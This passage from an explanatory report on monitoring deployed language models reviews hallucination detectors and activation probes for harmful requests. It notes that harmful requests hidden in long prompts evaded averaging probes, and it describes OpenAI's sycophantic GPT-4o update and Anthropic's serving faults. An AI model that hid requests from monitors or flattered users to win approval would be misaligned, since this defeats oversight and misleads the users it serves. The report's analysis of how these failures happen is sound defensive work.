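*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested six detectors, including semantic entropy, on three sets of questions. Earlier studies had often decided which answers were wrong by using ROUGE, a score that measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE can mark a long but correct answer as a hallucination. The new study used a language model to judge the answers instead. Human reviewers agreed with 74% of the language model's "wrong" labels, compared with 40% of ROUGE's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the difference would be smaller on typical answers.

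Some detectors did much worse under the new judge. Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's tokens were on average, fell from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584 in the worst case. That is a 31% drop from the original score, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. Semantic entropy held up best. Its average went from 0.751 to 0.760 for one model and from 0.782 to 0.712 for the other, and it was the best of the six for both.

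But the study also found that wrong answers tended to be longer, so a detector could do fairly well by measuring length alone. When the prompts included example answers, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for the other. Semantic entropy, which required ten extra answers, had averages of 0.77 and 0.73, improvements of 0.10 and 0.04.

Semantic entropy did less well in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table shows average AUROCs on question answering for four of the detectors.

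| Detector | What it needs | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate, in words | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy | Five extra answers and their probabilities | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SAPLMA (a probe) | Internal state and labelled examples | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

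Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models and needed only one answer. Other methods based on repeated sampling were more competitive on mathematics and code. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B but ranked perplexity and semantic entropy in opposite orders. Li, Fang and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten, included multiple-choice questions, and left out refusals, which the earlier study had counted as errors. These differences may explain the reversal, but a team deciding whether repeated sampling is worth the extra computation would want an advantage that holds under such changes.

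*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports a flaw in the test data. Four of the paper's six datasets put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On one of these, a program that only compared the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the language model. One probe scored 0.96 on that dataset but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

The best probes did much better on HaluBench, a dataset without this flaw, with an AUROC of 0.91. SelfCheckGPT, which samples ten extra answers and looks for contradictions, scored 0.54. Even here, the wording program reached 0.77, so part of the probes' success may come from the text. On another dataset, where models answered from supplied documents, the same probes did no better than chance.

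All three studies used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how well these detectors would work on the leading commercial models of 2026.

### What a customer of a hosted model can obtain

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can use any of the four detectors in the table. Most customers use a hosted model, sending text to a provider's servers and getting text back. Providers of closed models generally don't give access to the model's internal state, which rules out probes. Some models return token probabilities as logarithms, called "logprobs".

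Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often don't return log probabilities (logprobs). Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on its cloud service lists logprobs and temperature, which controls how much repeated answers vary, among the settings that reasoning models don't support. A customer can still send the same question ten times and compute the discrete version of semantic entropy, but can't adjust how much the answers vary and has to pay for the reasoning each time. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 50-token answer, ten extra answers take 20,500 tokens.

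Posts on OpenAI's user forum show how this affects developers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer says they had to remove logprobs after switching from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini, and asks for another way to score confidence. *GPT-5.1/5.2* is by a developer who used token probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels. The probabilities were available with reasoning turned off, but disappeared when the developer also required the output to follow a fixed format. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support logprobs.

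Google's Gemini had a similar restriction and did not yet return logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface, according to an answer Jiri_Podivin received on Google's developer forum (*OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*). That answer doesn't cover Google's own interface. The OpenAI posts cover models up to GPT-5.3, and newer models may have different rules.

The posts are evidence that some developers built confidence scores from token probabilities, though they don't name their products. They also show a risk of depending on a provider for those probabilities, since a model upgrade removed them altogether. This goes further than the problem Krumpl's team found, where a new training recipe can make a classifier more accurate but its detector worse.

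### Calibration after training

Token probabilities, where customers can get them, may also be poorly calibrated. Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the further training makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

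Language models guess confidently partly because of how developers score their answers. Most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so training for a high score encourages guessing.

Reasoning training has a similar effect. It typically rewards a model for reaching an answer that software can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that the models it tested on mathematics had calibration errors above 0.3, or 30 percentage points, before this training, mostly because they were overconfident. The training made them more overconfident.

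The damage isn't inevitable. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) traces it to rewards that depend only on whether the answer is right, and proposes a training method that also accounts for the model's uncertainty. The resulting models were accurate and well calibrated, though they were tested mainly on mathematics.

A customer can instead ask the model to state its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that found such statements better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. The low scores for stated confidence in the table are consistent with this finding, since even well-calibrated confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones.

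### Probes that use a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, carry information about the text that the model uses to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

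*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented use of activation probes in a major product. The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes don't estimate whether Gemini's answers are correct, and they aren't OOD detectors. The work is relevant here because an academic method failed when its inputs changed, and the team redesigned it for production.

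The change was in prompt length. The team trained its probes mostly on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts up to about a million. To test the probes on long prompts, the team put harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code. They also measured false alarms on harmless programming requests, with and without added code.

| Detector | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
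|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.01% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Two existing designs, the averaging linear probe and the attention probe, missed most attacks in long prompts. A test that used only short prompts would not have revealed this failure.

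### Why some probes fail on long prompts

The averaging probe fails because the harmless text outweighs the request. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and every harmless token scores −1. The request alone averages +5. With 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it may still miss a harmful request in a long prompt. If there are 9,000 harmless tokens for every harmful one, and each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the request makes up only 10% of the total weight. If harmful tokens score 5 and harmless tokens score −1, the prompt's score is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.4, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

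If a probe uses the highest score instead of an average, extra text can't dilute the signal from an attack. MultiMax does this, and it missed only 0.4% of attacks in long prompts. But taking the maximum over 900,000 tokens gives harmless text many chances to produce a high score, and MultiMax wrongly flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts.

The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average as its score. Distant text can't dilute this score, and one odd token has less influence because the probe averages it with its neighbours. The team chose this design for its further experiments.

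The ordinary attention probe also worked when the team trained it on long prompts, missing only 1.3% of the attacks in them. But the activations for these prompts didn't fit in the memory of Google's processors, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. A better probe design achieved similar results when trained only on short examples.

### Combining a probe with a language model

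Google could instead have another language model read every prompt. In this role, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% across all the tests, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-window probe. But the probe used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million prompts ask for help with an attack. At its error rates on short prompts, the rolling-window probe would catch 91 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, a precision of 1.3%. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would annoy many legitimate users, but running a second check on only the flagged prompts would take far less computation than checking all million with a language model.

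Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two classifiers in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade uses the probe's classification if the probe's score is very low or very high, and otherwise passes the prompt to Flash. At one setting, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the computation. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash also gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. The error bars are wide, so the advantage in accuracy is less certain than the saving in computation.

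San Diego's successor to COMPOSER similarly sent uncertain sepsis scores to a language model. Both this system and Google's defer to a machine instead of a person. If a shift in traffic made many more scores uncertain, Google would need more processors, which it can probably add faster than Waymo can add trained staff.

The work informed Google's deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, one of the clearest cases of a company adapting an academic method and putting it into production. However, the published error rates come from test sets, and Kramár and colleagues don't report how many alarms the deployed probes raise or how many are correct.

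### Leaving out a whole dataset

Google's team noticed the problem with long prompts because it tested probes on data unlike their training data, which many studies of similar classifiers don't do. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much difference such testing makes for probes that detect malicious prompts, including harmful requests and instructions hidden in emails or documents. It combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total.

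The usual test is cross-validation. Researchers shuffle the prompts from all the datasets, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset.

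| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Leaving out a whole dataset is the fairer test because a classifier can otherwise succeed by recognizing where a prompt came from. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. One contains only harmless emails from the energy company Enron, so a probe can label them correctly by recognizing their style, without learning anything about attacks. Such shortcuts are easy to learn. A separate classifier using the same kind of activations identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. Prompts in a working product come from none of these datasets, so the shortcuts won't help there.

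A probe trained on some of the Enron emails correctly cleared 99.2% of the others. When Fomin left the whole dataset out of training, the probe cleared only 82.6%. Based on the first result, a company that scanned 100,000 ordinary emails a day might expect 800 false alarms a day but get 17,400.

Datasets that mix harmless and malicious prompts had the problem too. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that was split evenly between the two, but by only 1.2 points on another. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, and none closed the gap. Removing the information that identifies a dataset made the results slightly worse overall, perhaps because some of that information also helps detect attacks.

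The left-out AUROCs may exaggerate the decline a little, because each combines scores from many separately trained probes, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. This problem doesn't affect the accuracy figures for single datasets. The test can also be too easy if the left-out dataset closely resembles one that remains, or too hard if it is unlike anything the product will receive.

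Companies use probes despite these problems. Fomin cites a 2025 Goodfire AI report on putting probes into production at Rakuten to detect personal information. A team with its own traffic can leave one customer's or product's data out of training and test on it, which would probably predict performance on the next customer better than a public dataset.

Hallucination probes need the same test. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on new questions from that dataset but only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets. SAPLMA's scores of 0.74 to 0.81 in the earlier table also come from training and testing on the same datasets, so they would probably be lower in a product whose users ask different kinds of questions.

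## What provider postmortems say about undetected degradation

Hallucination detectors look for wrong answers from a model that is running as intended. But answers can also get worse because of a fault in the serving software, which sends each request to a machine, runs the model and turns its probabilities into text. These faults can occur without any change in users' questions or the model's weights, in which case a drift detector has no distribution shift to find. The best public evidence on serving faults comes from postmortems, the reports in which companies explain past incidents.

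### Outages in an old Google pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. It classifies each outage by whether the cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from the pipeline's distributed design, which spreads work over many coordinated machines. For instance, a model learning from wrongly labelled examples would be a machine-learning problem, and a job stopping because one machine never received its files would be a distributed-systems problem.

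By the count usually cited from their talk, 60 of the 96 outages had causes outside machine learning and had more to do with the distributed design. Even a perfect drift detector could therefore have caught at most 36, and probably fewer, since some machine-learning faults don't change the data.

The review covers one pipeline at one company, before the era of chatbots. It also counts only outages, which somebody noticed, so it can't show how often a model got worse undetected. A year later, Underwood told other engineers in *ML Outage Fable* (2021) that model quality is hard to monitor and that the public is therefore often the first to detect an incident.

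### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). An unchanging file rules out changes to the weights, but the model's answers also depend on the software that runs it.

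By August 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and each needed its own optimizations. That month, three serving faults overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives their dates and, for one of them, the share of requests affected.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
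| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September, everywhere by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Most probable token dropped | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

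The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change greatly increased the number, and the worst hour came two days later.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect that many users. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of being affected. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and some users got repeated poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. Misrouting was much less common on Amazon's cloud, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Google's cloud was barely affected.

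The character fault came from a configuration error on servers with Google's chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The dropped-token fault was the hardest to find. At each step, the software is supposed to choose from the most probable tokens, which together cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. To save time, it used an approximate method to find these tokens. For certain batch sizes and model settings, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 97%, the software might then have to choose from tokens that shared the remaining 3%.

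A patch from December 2024 had hidden this problem. Anthropic's engineers had added it to work around a related error that occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the patch, which exposed the deeper fault. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

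### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checked a new version with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also tried it themselves, and a small "canary" group of users received it first. The evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

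Noise can hide such a fault, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Claude normally solves 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks, and misrouting a request halves its chance of success. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls from 80% to 79.7%, while chance alone typically moves the measured score by about 1.3 points. Detecting the drop reliably would take about 245,000 tasks before the change and as many after it. If 16% were misrouted, the expected score would fall to 73.6%, and 1,000 tasks would very probably be enough to detect the drop.

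Using a benchmark to detect degradation assumes that its requests take the same route as users' requests. A benchmark of any size would show no decline if it ran on a correctly configured test server. One of Anthropic's remedies was therefore to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software.

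User reports eventually revealed the faults but were hard to interpret. Early reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic had no good way to match them with recent changes to its systems and did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

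Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The company plans to develop better tools for investigating user reports without loosening these limits.

Faults that produce error messages are much easier to detect. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company posted a public notice six minutes later. The misrouted requests of 2025 returned fluent answers, and Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix.

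### Which detectors could have seen the serving faults

Anthropic's postmortem mentions no drift detector or uncertainty estimate, so the incident isn't evidence that either failed. A drift detector that compared prompts with earlier ones would have missed the faults, because they didn't change what users asked. An out-of-distribution detector would have missed them too, because it scores the same inputs.

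Monitoring the outputs would have been more promising. Thai words are normally so rare in answers to English questions that a simple count should expose them, and Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. A count of short requests that reached the long-prompt servers might have revealed the routing fault, and neither count requires an academic method.

An uncertainty estimate might have revealed the dropped tokens, depending on where engineers measured it. In the "Paris" example, the software writes a word that the model gave a probability of 3% or less. A monitor that recorded the original probabilities would show a sharp rise in the answer's perplexity. But if it used probabilities recalculated after "Paris" was dropped, the substitute could look like a confident choice.

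A monitor that relied on confidence scores from the same server would probably have missed the character fault, because the fault raised the probability of the wrong tokens and so would have given them high scores. A healthy copy of the model on another server could score the text instead, though this would require extra computation.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's best-known quality incident had a different cause, a deliberate change to the model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency to please the user that researchers call sycophancy.

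OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before release, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

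OpenAI weighed favourable numbers against a vague objection and released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was probably poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used these ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Estimating a model's accuracy from its own confidence is similarly circular.

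OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It found the problem much faster than Anthropic found its routing fault, perhaps because the new behaviour reached all users of the model at once.

A drift detector on users' prompts would not have helped, since the prompts hadn't caused the change. A detector on the answers would have raised an alarm, but it would do so for every update meant to change the model's personality, so OpenAI could not have used the alarm to tell whether this change was harmful. Uncertainty estimates would probably have missed the problem, because a model can give a flattering answer with high confidence. Only a direct measurement of sycophancy could have caught the problem in advance,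 and OpenAI has since added such evaluations to its release process.

The closest thing to a warning was the testers' unease, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It doesn't say how often testers had raised similar concerns about updates that turned out well, which would help show whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI has promised to give such judgments more weight and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early.

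### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had another long quality problem less than a year after its serving faults. For about six weeks, Claude Code users complained of symptoms that varied with when they used it and which features they used, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The causes were three changes to the product around the model, each meant to save time or tokens. The dates come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April.

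| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

In Anthropic's tests, the lower reasoning effort made answers slightly less capable and waits much shorter for most tasks, which the company judged a good trade. After complaints, it made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default. It then reversed the reduction in effort. A better detector would have helped little, because Anthropic had already measured the loss and its mistake was in how it weighed that loss.

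The deletion bug went undetected. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made each change to a program. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug removed all but the latest block of reasoning from every request. Claude kept working without that record and seemed forgetful and repetitive.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Staff who used Claude Code didn't catch the bug either. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Once engineers began looking for the bug, they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

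A drift detector could have caught this bug because the full requests reaching the model lacked the earlier reasoning, even though the users hadn't changed. A monitor that tracked the amount of reasoning per request, separately for resumed sessions, should have shown a sharp fall on 26 March. Engineers might still have dismissed the alarm, since they had just released a feature that was supposed to delete some reasoning.

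Failed cache lookups may have been a clearer sign of the bug. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but the bug kept changing the conversation, so the cached text no longer matched and requests had to be processed afresh. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that customers were using up their allowances too quickly. The design called for only one deletion, so a rise in failed lookups during resumed sessions would have been hard to explain as intended.

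The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drift detector would only have confirmed that the instructions had changed, which the engineers already knew.

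Anthropic now intends to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions. That should catch more faults but, as with daily drift tests, more checks mean more false alarms. Confirming that a small drop is real takes many tasks. If the 3% drop meant three percentage points on a benchmark where Claude solves 80% of the tasks, each run would need about 2,900 tasks. A drop that appears in two models, as this one did, is less likely to be chance.

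The company also plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to release risky changes gradually, with a waiting period for problems to surface.

Some customers had done their own monitoring. The blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, by rentierdigital, reports that an AI director at the chipmaker AMD analysed 6,852 sessions and published the results on 2 April, 21 days before Anthropic confirmed the faults. Anthropic had been investigating since early March and fixed the deletion bug eight days after the analysis appeared, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. But a large customer has an advantage because it can read all of its own sessions, while privacy rules restrict what Anthropic's engineers can see.

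### What companies leave out

Companies decide which incidents to explain and which figures to give, as Waymo did in its account of the San Francisco blackout. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that "we don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic published the share of requests affected by the routing fault but not by the other two faults. OpenAI gave no scores from its evaluations or its A/B test, so outsiders can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

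The reports also can't be used to estimate how often monitoring works, and they probably exaggerate the share of faults that users find first. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote them after many users had complained in public. A company has little reason to publish a long explanation of a fault that its monitor caught within an hour, and it can't publish one about a fault that nobody ever notices.

Public pressure can also shape the wording of postmortems. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. In its April report, the company says it never intentionally degrades its models. But it did decide to lower the default reasoning effort, so that statement can be true only if "models" means the weights and not the product people use.

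Many incidents get only a short status notice. The first entry in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on 27 October, listed three affected parts of the API but gave no cause. "Degraded performance" can mean slow responses, failed requests or worse answers, so a customer who reads only that can't tell whether to wait or to recheck answers they have already received.

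## How common these failures are: surveys and reviews

Reviews and surveys cover many more systems than published incident reports, but reviews count publications, and surveys count answers from people who may not know what happened to every alarm. None of the studies below followed a group of deployed detectors over time.

### Nine live evaluations among 78

The broadest evidence is the November 2026 review of monitoring practice by Naveed and colleagues. Their search of four academic databases, a preprint server and Google returned 7,186 results, and they followed citations from the relevant ones. They kept 94 sources: 37 journal and conference papers and 57 others, mostly product websites and preprints. Of the 94, 16 describe practitioners' habits and problems, and the other 78 present a monitoring method or tool.

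| Evidence that the method or tool works | Journal and conference papers | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Only 12% of the 78 report a live evaluation, mainly because product websites rarely report any evaluation. Among the journal and conference papers, a third (8 of 24) report a live evaluation.

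The reviewers excluded any method that practitioners had neither developed nor used, even if it had good benchmark results. This rule probably removed most papers on ensembles and OOD detectors from the count, so the share of all published methods with a live evaluation must be much lower than a third.

The review names four of the nine live evaluations as examples:

- AlerTiger is the LinkedIn monitor that predicts each statistic's normal range.
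- Data Sentinel checks data against rules that engineers write. Its paper is one of the few that report a business measure.
- Tyra is a research prototype for models used in public policy. The review associates it with threshold checks on true outcomes.
- Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's trained filters for harmful requests and answers.

By these descriptions, none of the four is an ensemble or an OOD detector. The review doesn't list the other five. It cites Google's data-validation paper and two papers on Amazon's SageMaker tools among the academic evaluations, but doesn't identify which of those were live.

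It doesn't give separate results for the nine either. Across all the evaluations, researchers mostly measured detection accuracy, data quality and operational overhead such as latency. They rarely measured whether monitoring helped staff or the business. Some treated a model's improvement after an alarm as evidence that the monitor worked, but this evidence is indirect because the improvement also depends on how people responded.

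Vendors often cite adoption figures instead, but these don't show how many alarms are correct. For example, Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Sentry reports that over 600 Anthropic engineers use Sentry's. Vendor surveys are no better as evidence when they don't include who was surveyed or how.

### Thresholds, concept drift and proxies

The review also counts how many sources report each problem with monitoring and how many offer at least a partial remedy.

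| Problem | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring drift and telling it from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Poor alerts and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Late or missing true outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Balancing coverage, cost and false alarms | 19 | 9 |
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |

Twice as many sources offer help with drift as report it as a problem. But more sources report problems with the tradeoffs that determine whether a drift alarm is useful than offer help with them. The most frequently reported problem, in 31 sources, is finding which part of a system caused a fault, and a better detector would help little with that.

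Both complaints about poor alerts and remedies for them are common. Many tools let a team set an alert threshold, and some adjust it automatically. The review still lists repeated alarms, false alarms and the lack of a principled way to choose thresholds as unsolved problems. It counts a source as addressing a problem if the source covers any part of it, so the 19 remedies may be only partial.

Only two of the 94 sources cover monitoring for concept drift. Far more cover monitoring for changes in inputs or predictions, which teams can measure without waiting for outcomes. These changes are proxies for the accuracy that teams care about. Naveed and colleagues recommend later checking a proxy against true outcomes or expert judgment, using a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases, because checking only flagged cases would not show what the monitor missed.

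All these figures count publications, not deployments, so a product with thousands of customers counts the same as a prototype with one user. The reviewers also didn't grade the quality of their sources or verify their claims. The counts are therefore good evidence about what researchers and vendors write about, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### What 91 practitioners reported

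Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They recruited 63 mainly through LinkedIn and 28 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About four fifths lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and about half had at most three years' experience with machine learning.

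About 70% of respondents had encountered problems in a running system. Of the problems they described, 38% concerned the quality of the model's output (including drift) and 25% concerned slow responses. Infrastructure accounted for 14%, security and privacy for 11%, and fairness for 8%.

In all, 77% of respondents said they monitor their systems. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which the paper cites, found that most production models have no monitoring. Both results could be right, because a respondent who monitors only one of five models still counts toward the 77%.

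About three quarters of survey respondents who monitored had encountered problems, compared with about half of those who didn't. The survey can't show whether this is because monitoring reveals problems that would otherwise go unnoticed or because teams start monitoring after something goes wrong.

Respondents relied heavily on simple statistics with thresholds. They most often monitored model performance, response times, computing resources and drift. To detect drift, some used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which both compare two distributions. This is direct evidence that practitioners use textbook drift tests, but the paper doesn't report how many use them or how often the tests raise false alarms.

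Detecting and fixing a problem took at least three days for about 40% of respondents, and more than a week for 12%. Those times combine detection, diagnosis and repair, so the delay in a slow case may be unrelated to the detector.

The most relevant question, about difficulties with monitoring, got the fewest answers. Only 34% of participants responded, or about 31 people. The researchers sorted the answers into four themes:

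| Theme | Share | Includes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work and cost | 40% | Alert fatigue, storage, learning new tools |
| Setup and configuration | 31% | Choosing metrics and alert thresholds |
| Integration | 21% | Connecting monitors to existing systems |
| Data quality and availability | 8% | Missing true outcomes, privacy |

The survey doesn't give a separate share for either alert fatigue or threshold setting, so it can't show how common alert fatigue is. If each of the 31 people gave one answer, about 12 of those answers fell under the largest theme. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, that theme's true share could then be anywhere from about 24% to 56%.

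Surprisingly few answers concerned missing outcomes, given how much of the research deals with label delay. Perhaps teams still struggling to connect a monitor don't yet worry about whether its alarms match the true outcomes. When asked what they wanted from better tools, respondents most often chose automatic setup and deployment of monitors (19% of selections), followed by better monitoring of model performance (18%).

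### What teams record

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked what information teams keep about a running model. They held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They judged four of the groups to be at an early stage of monitoring and one to be advanced.

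| Information recorded | Groups, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Summaries of predictions, such as the share that are positive | 6 |
| Statistics on the inputs a model receives | 5 |
| Actions taken because of predictions | 4 |
| Results of those actions, such as sales | 4 |
| The model's speed or volume of requests | 3 |
| A map of how data flow through the system | 2 |
| Rules for valid inputs, such as a plausible age range | 2 |

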